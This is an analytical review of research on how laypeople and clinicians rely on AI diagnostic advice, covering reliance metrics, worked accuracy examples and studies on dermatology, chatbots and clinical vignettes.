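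Neither RAIR nor RSR means much by itself. Someone who switches to the AI's answer in 70% of disagreements without looking at the case has a RAIR of 0.7, which seems impressive, and an RSR of 0.3. To show that she can tell good advice from bad, she has to switch more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong, which means her RAIR must exceed 1 − RSR.

The two kinds of measure can also give conflicting results for the same behaviour. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists rated skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and for a malignant lesion only answers above 60 counted as right. If the AI's advice is 80, a dermatologist who moves from 50 to 62 has a weight of advice of 0.4 and counts as having switched to the right answer. Another who moves from 30 to 55 has a higher weight, 0.5, but does not count as having switched.

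### From reliance to accuracy

How much someone gains from advice depends on her RAIR and RSR, and also on how often she and the AI are right to begin with. Before the advice arrives, every case belongs to one of four groups: both are right, both are wrong, only the AI is right, or only the person is right. Assume that people change their answer only to adopt the AI's. Advice then makes no difference to accuracy when both are right or both are wrong. When only the AI is right, the person corrects a share of her mistakes equal to RAIR. When only the person is right, she abandons a share of her correct answers equal to 1 − RSR. Therefore:

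change in accuracy = P(person wrong, AI right) × RAIR − P(person right, AI wrong) × (1 − RSR)

Küper and colleagues' data can be used to check the assumption. Their dermatologists, who mostly kept their own answers (RAIR 0.10, RSR 0.86), gave 5,352 pairs of answers. They gained 139 right answers by following the AI and lost 82 the same way, so the formula gives an improvement of 1.1 percentage points. Only nine answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right after the AI had agreed with the dermatologist, and including them lowers the improvement to 1.0 points.

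For example, a layperson who is right 60% of the time judges 1,000 yes-or-no cases with advice from an AI that is right in 85% of them. The AI's errors are independent of hers, so it is no more likely to fail on the cases she finds hard. She gets 400 cases wrong on her own, and the AI is right in 340 of those. With a RAIR of 0.7, she corrects 238. Of the 600 she gets right, the AI is wrong in 90. With an RSR of 0.4, she keeps her correct answer in 36 of these and switches to the wrong one in 54. Her number of correct answers rises from 600 to 784.

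A clinician who is right 80% of the time has less to gain. The AI is right in 170 of her 200 errors, and with a RAIR of 0.3 she corrects 51 of them. The AI is wrong in 120 of the cases she gets right, and with an RSR of 0.9 she switches to a wrong answer in 12 of them. The table also shows the results if both people rely in the same way on an AI that is right only 55% of the time.

| Person and AI accuracy | Right before advice | Gained | Lost | Right after advice | AI errors the person avoids |
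|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson, 85% | 600 | 238 | 54 | 784 | 36 of 150 |
| Clinician, 85% | 800 | 51 | 12 | 839 | 108 of 150 |
| Layperson, 55% | 600 | 154 | 162 | 592 | 108 of 450 |
| Clinician, 55% | 800 | 33 | 36 | 797 | 324 of 450 |

These people are invented, and in reality a blurred photograph might mislead both the person and the AI. When their errors overlap in this way, they disagree less often, so both the gains and the losses are smaller.

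### Deference can pay

With the better AI, the layperson gains 184 right answers and the clinician only 39, although the layperson avoids just 36 of the AI's 150 errors. If she adopted every answer the AI gave, she would do better still, getting 850 cases right, but she would avoid none of its errors. Deference can therefore raise a person's average accuracy while leaving her unable to catch a mistake. This becomes dangerous if the AI gets worse without her noticing, perhaps because a clinic changes its camera. If the AI's accuracy is 55%, someone who defers completely gets only 550 cases right, fewer than the layperson gets alone.

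The careful clinician doesn't beat the better AI either. Schemmer and colleagues show that a person with advice does better than the AI alone only if she corrects more AI errors than she rejects right answers. The clinician corrects 108 errors but rejects 119 right answers, so she gets 11 fewer cases right than the AI. If she accepted 40% of the AI's valid corrections instead of 30%, and her RSR stayed the same, she would get 856 cases right, more than the AI.

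In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) calculate how accurate people would be if they couldn't tell right advice from wrong at all. If an AI is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, someone who follows a random half of its advice will be right 50% of the time. Someone who follows a random 90% will be right 66% of the time, despite being no better at judging the advice.

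Schoeffer and colleagues also imagine two kinds of explanation that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one kind, people follow only 30% of the advice and reject all of the wrong advice, along with much of the right advice. With the other, they follow 90% and accept all of the wrong advice. If a study reported only accuracy, the two would look equally good.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance, meaning following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

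### Agreement is weak evidence

The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives a formula for it, and eight of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported it. The fraction can be high without overreliance, because a clinician and an AI that are both usually right will often agree anyway. In the worked example, the clinician's final answers match the better AI's in 773 of 1,000 cases, but her answers already matched in 710 cases before she saw any advice.

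As in the X-ray experiment, even agreement with wrong advice may be a coincidence. The clinician gives the wrong answer in 42 of the 150 cases where the AI is wrong. She would have got 30 of them wrong without help, so the advice misled her in only 12. Ten of the studies in the review use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts all 42 as overreliance. RSR counts only the 12. The other 30 errors still matter to patients, but making the clinician more sceptical of the AI wouldn't necessarily prevent them, because she would have made them without it.

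### What the measures miss

Some studies never ask physicians for their own judgement before showing them advice. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, asked three physicians to rank three AI models' answers to clinical cases by how willing they would be to adopt them. The researchers counted ranking a wrong answer first as overreliance. But they don't know what the physician would have decided alone, and a physician can also rank a wrong answer first because the other two were worse. The ranking is better evidence of which model physicians preferred than of whether they would have adopted its wrong answer.

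Asking for a first judgement changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure, because someone who has already committed to an answer may stick to it. Schemmer and colleagues accept that this could explain the low RAIR in their experiment, and that thinking about a case first may reduce overreliance. Schoeffer and colleagues add that in many real decisions, people make no independent judgement before they see the AI's answer. A doctor who sees the AI's verdict next to the photograph may therefore defer to it more than the two-step experiments suggest. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a statistical model that infers how much people rely on the AI without asking them to answer first, an approach that Schoeffer and colleagues credit to Tejeda and co-authors.

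A low RSR can also reflect sensible behaviour. When the layperson in the example disagrees with the better AI, the AI is right in 340 cases out of 430, or 79%. If she can't tell which cases are the exceptions, she should switch to the AI's answer every time, and the other 90 cases will count as overreliance under RSR. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this use of hindsight by comparing each person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks the answer with the better expected result. This comparison can distinguish the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss due to following it in the wrong cases.

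Guo and colleagues also weight errors by how bad they are, whereas RAIR, RSR and accuracy weight all errors equally, even though errors in medicine are rarely equally bad. Suppose the 51 cases the clinician gained were all harmless moles that she would otherwise have had removed, and the 12 she lost were all melanomas that she now leaves alone. She has 39 more right answers, but her patients are worse off if missing a melanoma is more than about four times as bad as an unnecessary operation. It surely is, since a missed melanoma can kill. A study of diagnosis should therefore report missed disease and false alarms separately.

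Experimenters usually decide how often the AI is wrong, and their choice can determine whether advice appears to help. Küper and colleagues made their AI misclassify 5 of the 24 lesions. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that could tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with 86% accuracy, but chose the reviews so that it was right about only half of them. This was useful because an AI that rarely errs gives researchers few chances to see how people respond to its errors. But among participants who saw the advice without explanations, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. With the AI at its normal accuracy, the same RAIR and RSR would have produced a gain of about nine percentage points, assuming the participants' errors were independent of the AI's.

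Even that estimate assumes people would treat a better AI the same way. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments by Dunning and co-authors in which people relied too much on highly accurate systems and too little on less accurate ones. The participants who judged hotel reviews had little chance to adjust their reliance, because the researchers didn't tell them how accurate the AI was and gave them feedback only on two practice reviews. A doctor who uses the same software for a year will form an opinion of it and can adjust.

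RAIR and RSR leave out cases of initial agreement, so they also miss how advice affects confidence in those cases. According to *Right, No Matter Why*, people become more confident in their final decision after receiving advice, whether or not they take it. If the family doctor wrongly thinks the mole is harmless and the software agrees, his answer stays the same, but he may now feel sure enough to skip the three-month follow-up.

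The measures also fit some kinds of AI better than others. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that most of this research concerns systems that give a single label, such as "malignant", which a person can accept or reject. Of the usual measures, only the weight of advice works for other kinds of answers, and only if they are numbers. A chatbot might instead send a patient five paragraphs, some right and some wrong, with no single label or number. Researchers can still score her decision before and after she reads the reply, but they have to decide what the chatbot advised.

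## Why laypeople defer to AI advice

Very few laypeople say they want an AI to make medical decisions without a doctor, yet many report relying on one when no doctor is there. The most detailed evidence of how they treat wrong advice comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments on skin disease appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In these experiments, 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians received AI advice that was sometimes wrong. The laypeople tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong, while the physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. However, the two groups did very different tasks, which makes the contrast between them harder to interpret.

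### Judging moles with an AI

The laypeople looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a nevus (an ordinary mole). None had a medical background, so the researchers first taught them the "ABCDE" rule, a checklist of warning signs such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and gave them two practice questions. Each person then judged 12 photographs from a set of 82, which was split evenly between melanomas and harmless moles and between light and dark skin. The researchers chose the 12 so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two, which is close to its usual accuracy.

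The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of support. One group saw only the AI's diagnosis and the model's confidence level. The other three groups each saw an explanation: a heat map of the areas that contributed most to the diagnosis, three similar photographs from the AI's training data, or a few bullet points from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

A separate image model made the diagnosis, and the researchers instructed GPT-4V to explain it to a layperson, using only signs visible in the photograph. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V's explanation therefore supported a wrong answer. In one example, the image model had misclassified an unusual-looking harmless mole as a melanoma, and the explanation included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged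 a confident tone. They ran the experiments in 2024, and a newer model might be more persuasive or more likely to express doubt.

Some participants judged each photograph before seeing the advice, then answered again after seeing it. Others saw the photograph and the advice together. In the first group, the advice raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows how much accuracy changed with each kind of support.

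| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures are percentage points, although people often quote them as percentages. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), quotes him as giving a gain of "about 13%" and a decline of "about 21%". The AI was right about 10 in every 12 photographs, so if the figures are points, the overall change in the last row should be (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.65, which is close to the 7.7 the researchers report. The other rows are also consistent with this, apart from small rounding differences.

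With the AI advice, people's accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11.1 points, but their accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The advice therefore prevented some false alarms but did not clearly help people recognise more cancers.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that a wrong model hurts performance more than a right one helps it. The table supports her claim. People judged most photographs correctly without help, so there were more correct answers for wrong advice to change than mistakes for right advice to fix. The larger harm therefore doesn't mean that people followed wrong advice more readily than right advice.

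Suppose that people in the language-model group were right about 70% of the time before the advice, whether or not the AI got the photograph right. They would then have corrected about 45% of their mistakes after right advice, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of about 0.45, and kept about 70% of their correct answers after wrong advice, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of about 0.70. That would suggest they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. But the photographs the AI got wrong may also have been harder for people. In that case, people had fewer correct answers to lose on those photographs and must have abandoned more than 30% of them.

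The ranking of the four kinds of support is less certain than the general pattern. Wrong advice clearly lowered accuracy. But the language-model group did not gain significantly more from right advice, or lose significantly more from wrong advice, than the group who saw only a diagnosis. The total swing in accuracy between right and wrong advice did differ significantly, at 34.5 points with language-model explanations and 23.2 points without any explanation (p = 0.03). This is fair evidence that a written explanation increases deference, although the swing was already about two-thirds as large when people saw only a label and a confidence score.

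### The physicians' harder task

The physicians had been in practice for six years on average. They looked at a photograph and typed in their three most likely diagnoses, rather than choosing between two answers, and software completed the names from a list of 445 skin diseases. Most cases involved one of four conditions that doctors diagnose less accurately on dark skin, including eczema and the rash of Lyme disease. The rest were other common conditions. The AI was right in about 79% of cases.

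Diagnosis was very difficult without an examination or any history of the patient. Before seeing advice, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and their three diagnoses included the right one 16.1% of the time. The advice raised these figures by about 21 and 43 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their first-choice accuracy changed by about two percentage points at most, whichever explanation they saw. Zewe's article concludes that clinicians caught the AI's errors, and Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a "firewall".

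These results don't show that physicians defer less than laypeople, because the physicians had almost no accuracy to lose. Each saw an average of 2.5 cases in which the AI was wrong and, at 11.5% accuracy, would have got about 0.3 of them right alone. Even if every physician had copied every wrong diagnosis, their accuracy on those cases could have fallen by at most 11.5 points, not 21. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has deferred, but her score stays the same. The laypeople started at about 70%, so the same behaviour would have lowered their accuracy much more.

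Because the two tasks are not directly comparable, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers classed participants as "deferential" if none of their final answers were correct in the cases where the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, and 7.3 points higher among people who knew less about skin disease than among those who knew more.

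This comparison is better evidence that expertise protects people, since everyone had the same task. The effect is modest, and knowing about skin disease seems to matter about as much as being a practising physician. The preprint's breakdown by years of experience does not show a steady trend, although Columbia DBMI describes resilience as having "scaled directly" with clinical experience. People with ten to 20 years of experience deferred less often than those with one to three years, but people with five to ten years, or with more than 20, did not differ detectably from the one-to-three-year group. Other experiments, covered in the next section, have found that wrong AI advice misleads physicians.

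Explanations also seem to have affected physicians differently from laypeople. Physicians' accuracy rose most when they saw only the diagnosis and confidence score (25.8 points) and least when they saw a language-model explanation (17.7 points), although this difference could be due to chance. The language-model explanations more clearly improved how well physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy, raising the correlation between the two from 0.08 to 0.49. When laypeople saw a wrong diagnosis, these explanations made their confidence track their accuracy less well.

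### Nothing to check the answer against

Xu, the lead author, thinks the two groups use an explanation for different purposes. In Zewe's article, he says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, while a non-expert can use the same explanation to form a first opinion. This is an interpretation of the results, because the researchers recorded participants' answers and confidence but not how they used the explanations.

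The interpretation also needs refining, because many of the laypeople had given their own answer moments before they saw the advice, and they still tended to follow the AI. They lacked a good reason to prefer their own answer. Suppose the woman with the mole thinks it looks dangerous because it has darkened, and the AI's explanation is that it is harmless because its border is regular. She can see that the border is regular but, unlike a dermatologist, she doesn't know whether that outweighs a change in colour, so she can't tell whether the explanation answers her worry. The difference between medical students and physicians fits this account, but it also fits others, such as physicians being more used to disagreeing with colleagues.

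Laypeople may also defer because they have little confidence in themselves. Participants rated their confidence in every answer, but the main analyses don't test whether they switched more often when they were unsure. Laypeople who had experience of skin disease were about seven points more confident than the others, without being more accurate, yet a larger share of them were deferential. That association was smaller and no longer significant in an analysis that included the people who saw the advice first, so it is only weak evidence. Still, if self-doubt were the main cause of deference, one would expect these people to defer less.

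The weakest performers deferred most. Before the advice, deferential laypeople were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the others. This might seem to be better evidence for self-doubt, since people who sensed that they were bad at the task would have reason to rely on advice. Xu says the people who could benefit most from AI are often the ones it is most likely to mislead.

But the researchers' definition of deference produces part of this result automatically. Each layperson saw only two photographs that the AI got wrong, and anyone who ended up wrong about both counted as deferential. Someone who ignored the AI and guessed would be wrong about both 25% of the time, compared with only 9% for someone who ignored it and was right 70% of the time. Weak performers would therefore be more common in the deferential group even if everyone had ignored the advice.

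The same problem is worse for the physicians. Their task was so hard that, to stay out of the deferential group, a physician usually had to make a difficult diagnosis correctly when the AI suggested something else. It's therefore unsurprising that the physicians who did were also more accurate at the start. A fairer test would count how often people switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it, as RAIR and RSR do.

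Two other associations are less open to this objection. Laypeople who reported more trust in the AI were more likely to be deferential, so their attitudes matched their behaviour. However, they filled in the questionnaire after judging the photographs, so they may have reported trusting the AI because they had just been following it. Deferential physicians did worse on a short test of reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, such as working out how long 50 printers take to print 50 pages if ten printers take ten seconds to print ten. Some deference may therefore come from a habit of accepting the first plausible answer rather than from a lack of medical knowledge.

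### Fluent writing as a sign of accuracy

Laypeople may also defer because a well-written explanation seems more likely to be true. Xu and colleagues suggest that a heat map takes effort to interpret, while a language model gives a complete story of how visible features lead to a diagnosis. To test part of this idea, they had three dermatologists score the explanations for correctness and informativeness, then divided them into high and low quality. Low-quality text was evidently still persuasive. When the AI's diagnosis was right but the explanation was poor, laypeople gained about 12 points more from a language model's text than from a heat map, and about nine points more than from similar photographs.

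Nobody varied the fluency itself, though, and the bullet points differed from the heat maps in several ways. For example, the participants had just learned the ABCDE rule, and the researchers had instructed GPT-4V to follow the same rule in its explanations. If people have been taught to look for irregular borders, reading that a border is irregular gives them some reason to be convinced, however the sentence is written. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that gave everyone the same content, but in polished prose for some and clumsy prose for others.

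*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), a study later published in *NEJM AI*, provides some independent support. Its 300 participants read answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers and a language model the others, which physicians had sorted into accurate and inaccurate ones. Trustworthiness ratings averaged 4.26 for the accurate AI answers, 4.06 for the inaccurate ones and 3.85 for the doctors' answers. The accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors', while the inaccurate ones scored about the same as the doctors'. Completeness ratings followed the same order.

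Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from an AI, so a high opinion of AI can't easily explain these ratings. Something in the text must explain them, plausibly its completeness, since a language model can easily write a longer and more thorough answer than a busy doctor. Participants also said they were likely to act on the inaccurate advice. But the study measured ratings and intentions, and participants had no illness of their own to worry about. It is strong evidence that laypeople can't recognise inaccurate medical text by reading it, but weaker evidence of what they would then do.

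### Seeing the answer first

People who see a number or an opinion before making their own judgement often stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring could contribute to deference if people start from the AI's diagnosis when forming their own. It could also affect what they see, if a phrase such as "irregular border" leads them to see an ambiguous edge as irregular. Xu and colleagues speculated about this second effect, but their experiment did not measure how people perceived the photographs.

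The researchers tested the first idea by changing when participants saw the AI's advice. Laypeople who saw it from the start gave more accurate first answers than those who worked alone, as one would expect with an AI that was usually right. When the researchers then hid the advice and asked them to reconsider, their accuracy stayed almost the same. By the second round, both groups had seen the same information, and their accuracy did not detectably differ.

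The share of deferential laypeople was about eight percentage points higher when the advice came first. Among physicians who saw language-model explanations, the difference was 19 points. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in the physicians' firewall, and the preprint calls the result "clear evidence" that people should make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's.

The evidence is unclear because neither difference was statistically significant after adjusting for other factors. The researchers divided 153 physicians among eight groups, or about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 percentage points amounts to three or four people. The direction of the differences is consistent with anchoring and with what other research on automation bias might suggest. A later section covers experiments designed mainly to test timing, which are a better basis for deciding whether physicians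 should see the AI's answer first.

### Whether deferring is a mistake

The laypeople in this experiment probably deferred too little. The AI was right on 83% of the photographs, while participants scored 75.8% after seeing its advice, so on average they would have done better by adopting all its answers. If their errors were independent of the AI's, the AI was right in about 68% of the cases where they disagreed with it. Participants the researchers classed as deferential gained about nine points from the advice, compared with about four for the others, and by the end the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

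Deferring to someone who knows more is also normal. Patients seldom check their doctor's reasoning, and few would do better if they tried. Someone who overrules a more accurate system after ten minutes of learning the warning signs of melanoma has probably made a mistake. In this experiment, the advice also made laypeople's judgements fairer. The researchers had trained the AI to be about equally accurate on light and dark skin, and its advice narrowed the gap in laypeople's accuracy between the two from about three points to under two.

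This argument depends on the AI being more accurate than the person, and on her having some reason to believe that it is. The table above gives an idea of how accurate it has to be. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and people respond to right and wrong advice as they did to the language-model explanations, then:

change in accuracy = *p* × 13.4 − (1 − *p*) × 21.1

The advice has no effect on average when *p* is about 0.61, and below that it makes people do worse. The threshold is 0.63 for a diagnosis without an explanation. A patient who photographs a mole at home gets no biopsy result unless she sees a doctor, so she may never find out how accurate her app is.

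The signs laypeople can see are poor guides to the quality of AI advice. Laypeople got as much help from a language model when its explanations were bad, and 300 readers trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as a doctor's. People who defer because a system has a good record will stop if that record gets worse, but those who defer because the writing is convincing will continue.

Complete deference also wastes whatever a person can contribute. Xu and colleagues found that the AI tended to do better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but did poorly with atypical symptoms and unexpected features in a photograph. On some of those photographs, most people were right and the AI was wrong.

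The experiment also left out the option that matters most to a real patient, which is to see a doctor. Its participants had to decide between melanoma and harmless mole, so their only alternative to trusting the AI was trusting themselves. If the woman with the mole follows an answer of "possible melanoma", she has to go to an appointment and worry for a while. If she follows an answer of "harmless" and it is wrong, she could die. Her own doubts are therefore a good enough reason to have a doctor look, even if the app is right more often than she is. This makes deference much easier to defend when the app's answer is "possible melanoma" than when it is "harmless". Misplaced confidence in an AI is likewise easier to correct when the patient still sees a doctor. Columbia DBMI describes patients who arrive at the clinic convinced of an AI's wrong diagnosis, so that the doctor has to talk them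 out of it as well as find the right one.

### When good advice doesn't get through

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) found that access to an accurate chatbot did not make laypeople accurate, which suggests that they don't simply adopt whatever an AI tells them. In this trial, the researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of medical problems and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

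When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

In the conversations, many participants left out important symptoms, so the chatbot had less information than when the researchers gave it the case directly. Small differences in wording also affected its advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in similar terms, and the chatbot advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In many other conversations, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition among several possibilities, but the participant left it out of their final answer.

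People can defer to an AI only when it gives them a single answer, so the chatbot users who received a correct suggestion and didn't use it weren't necessarily rejecting the advice. Xu and colleagues' participants saw one diagnosis, from an AI that had examined the same photograph they had, and could only agree or disagree. The chatbot users had to supply the evidence themselves and then choose from a list. Someone could believe everything the chatbot said and still choose wrongly, because choosing between three plausible conditions takes medical knowledge, which is what she was hoping to get from the chatbot.

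All three models date from 2024, and companies have since released much more capable ones, but it isn't clear how much this would change the result. On their own, the models already named a relevant condition in nearly every case, so more medical knowledge could add little there. A newer chatbot would have to help in other ways, such as asking about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned or ending with one clear recommendation. The models had more room to improve on the right level of care, which they got wrong in over 40% of cases. Developers can't settle the matter with medical exam questions or patients simulated by software, because Bean and colleagues found that neither predicted how real people would fare.

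*An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) reports a more recent and somewhat more encouraging result from a randomised study in *JAMA Dermatology*, in which people tried to identify skin conditions from photographs. Those who searched the web as usual were right 7.9% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those who saw an AI's predictions. A third group used a tool that looked like software but secretly relied on the opinions of a panel of dermatologists, and they were right 36.2% of the time.

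Here the AI worked from the photograph, so nobody had to describe a rash in words, which removed one of the obstacles the chatbot users faced. Accuracy nearly tripled, although more than three-quarters of the answers were still wrong. The people with the AI also felt more confident, but they were no better at understanding what to do next, which usually matters more to a patient than the diagnosis. The woman with the mole doesn't need to know the word "melanoma" to be safe, as long as she knows to have the mole examined this week.

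## When clinical expertise catches wrong AI advice

Clinicians' training should let them catch at least some of an AI's mistakes, because they usually have their own opinion to compare with its diagnosis, which most patients lack. Xu and colleagues' skin experiments can't show how often physicians do this, because the physicians got so few cases right without the AI that wrong advice could hardly lower their scores. Other experiments have had mixed results. Most intensive-care doctors in one quickly rejected dangerous advice, but physicians in another still believed an AI after seeing 60 patients whose results contradicted it.

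### What it takes to catch an error

Suppose the clinic's software labels a mole harmless when it is a melanoma. To catch the error, the family doctor first has to form his own expectation, in this case that the mole may be dangerous because it has darkened since the spring. Then he has to notice that the software's answer conflicts with that expectation. He needs evidence to settle the conflict, perhaps from examining the mole through a lighted magnifier. Finally, he has to act on what he finds and have the mole removed, despite the software's answer.

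He can fail at any of these steps, so small failure rates add up. For illustration, suppose he forms the right expectation in 80% of such cases and gets through each of the three later steps 90% of the time. He would then catch 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 58%, of the software's errors. His relative self-reliance (RSR) would be higher, about 73%, because it counts only the cases in which his first answer was right.

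When the doctor and the software are wrong in the same way, there is no conflict to notice. This is called *false confirmation* in a published exchange between two research groups, which includes *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (2024). The exchange also discusses clinicians who start with the right answer and switch to a wrong one. Among the best performers in the study under discussion, wrong diagnoses rose from 26 without AI support to 38 with it. Some of that rise may not be due to the AI. If the researchers chose the best performers by their unaided scores, a few had probably been lucky and would have done worse the second time anyway.

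Finding the evidence against wrong AI advice can take effort even when it is visible on the screen. On one X-ray in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, overlapping ribs could be mistaken for a nodule, but physicians should have been able to diagnose it correctly by magnifying the image and adjusting its contrast. Wrong advice also greatly reduced accuracy on two X-rays where physicians needed to know that disease behind the heart and at the top of the lungs is often missed. A physician who didn't know to check those areas would miss the evidence even after examining the rest of the image carefully.

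Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists were better at catching wrong advice than internal and emergency physicians. Each physician received two pieces of wrong advice, and 39 of the 138 radiologists gave the right diagnosis both times, compared with 22 of the 127 other physicians. Radiologists also rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, while the others rated it only 0.4 points lower. But 38 radiologists got both cases wrong. Some of them were otherwise very accurate, and nothing the researchers measured about the physicians predicted who would be misled.

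A clinician can also doubt the advice and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject an AI's recommendation in each of 21 short written cases. The recommendation was right in ten cases and wrong in 11. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748).

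This was a small pilot study, and participants didn't give a diagnosis of their own, so it's unknown how many of the 374 they would have got right alone. Most were nurses, who don't usually make the final diagnosis, and nobody verified their credentials. The study is still a reason not to assume that a clinician who feels uneasy about advice will reject it.

Intensive-care doctors did much better in *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (2023), by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues. The 38 doctors treated a simulated patient while wearing eye-tracking glasses. An AI recommended treatments, some of them unsafe. Most doctors promptly rejected the unsafe recommendations, and many asked a senior colleague for help. They paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, so they evidently noticed something was wrong.

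The doctors didn't check the AI's advice against the usual clinical sources. They seem to have compared it with what they already expected, which works well when the advice is plainly dangerous. A dose that was only slightly too high might not have looked wrong enough to stop them. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse also influenced a few doctors to accept an unsafe recommendation, so a colleague can make a doctor less likely to catch bad advice as well as more likely.

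### Physicians who kept believing the AI

In the experiments so far, clinicians could judge the advice using what they already knew about medicine. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians can tell from patients' results alone that an AI is wrong. They recruited 241 people online who said they worked as doctors, and analysed the answers of the 223 who passed attention checks, 105 in one experiment and 118 in the other. The most common specialty was general medicine, and participants averaged over ten years of experience.

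Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. After treating all 60, the physician rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

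The AI's classification was worthless, because both groups responded identically. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates:

effectiveness = P(recovery with the drug) − P(recovery without the drug)

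This gives 50 on their scale for the first experiment and 0 for the second. The physicians' average answers were quite different.

| Drug and AI's label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

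Physicians followed the AI's labels when deciding whom to treat, and they still believed the labels at the end. With a working drug, this would have harmed the patients labelled less sensitive. Physicians treated them about 34 percentage points less often than the others, and the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 points, so about 17 in every 100 of these patients would have stayed ill because of a meaningless label.

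Vinas and colleagues suggest that several biases worked together. Automation bias led the physicians to accept the label. They then gave the drug mainly to the patients they expected it to help, and so collected lopsided evidence. Finally, when a doctor treats many patients and many recover, treatment and recovery often coincide. People then tend to credit the treatment even if the patients would have recovered without it, an error psychologists call a causal illusion.

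The ratings fit the last part of this account well. For patients labelled highly sensitive, the average rating was close to 70 in both experiments, which was also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have reported how often their patients recovered on the drug, without subtracting how often untreated patients recovered. The researchers didn't test this, but it would explain why the physicians rated a useless drug almost as highly as a working one.

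The physicians also had few untreated patients to learn from. In the first experiment, the average physician withheld the drug from only about three of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive. Physicians could find out what happens without the drug only by withholding it from more patients, and those who thought it worked had good reason not to. In a real hospital, a controlled trial would answer this question before the drug reached physicians.

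The evidence against the labels was also weaker than it might seem. At the average rates in the first experiment, a physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. By a standard calculation, equal recovery rates in groups that small are compatible with a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points. A physician who assumed the hospital had tested its AI could therefore reasonably have kept some belief in the labels, and the average ratings differed by only 18.5 points.

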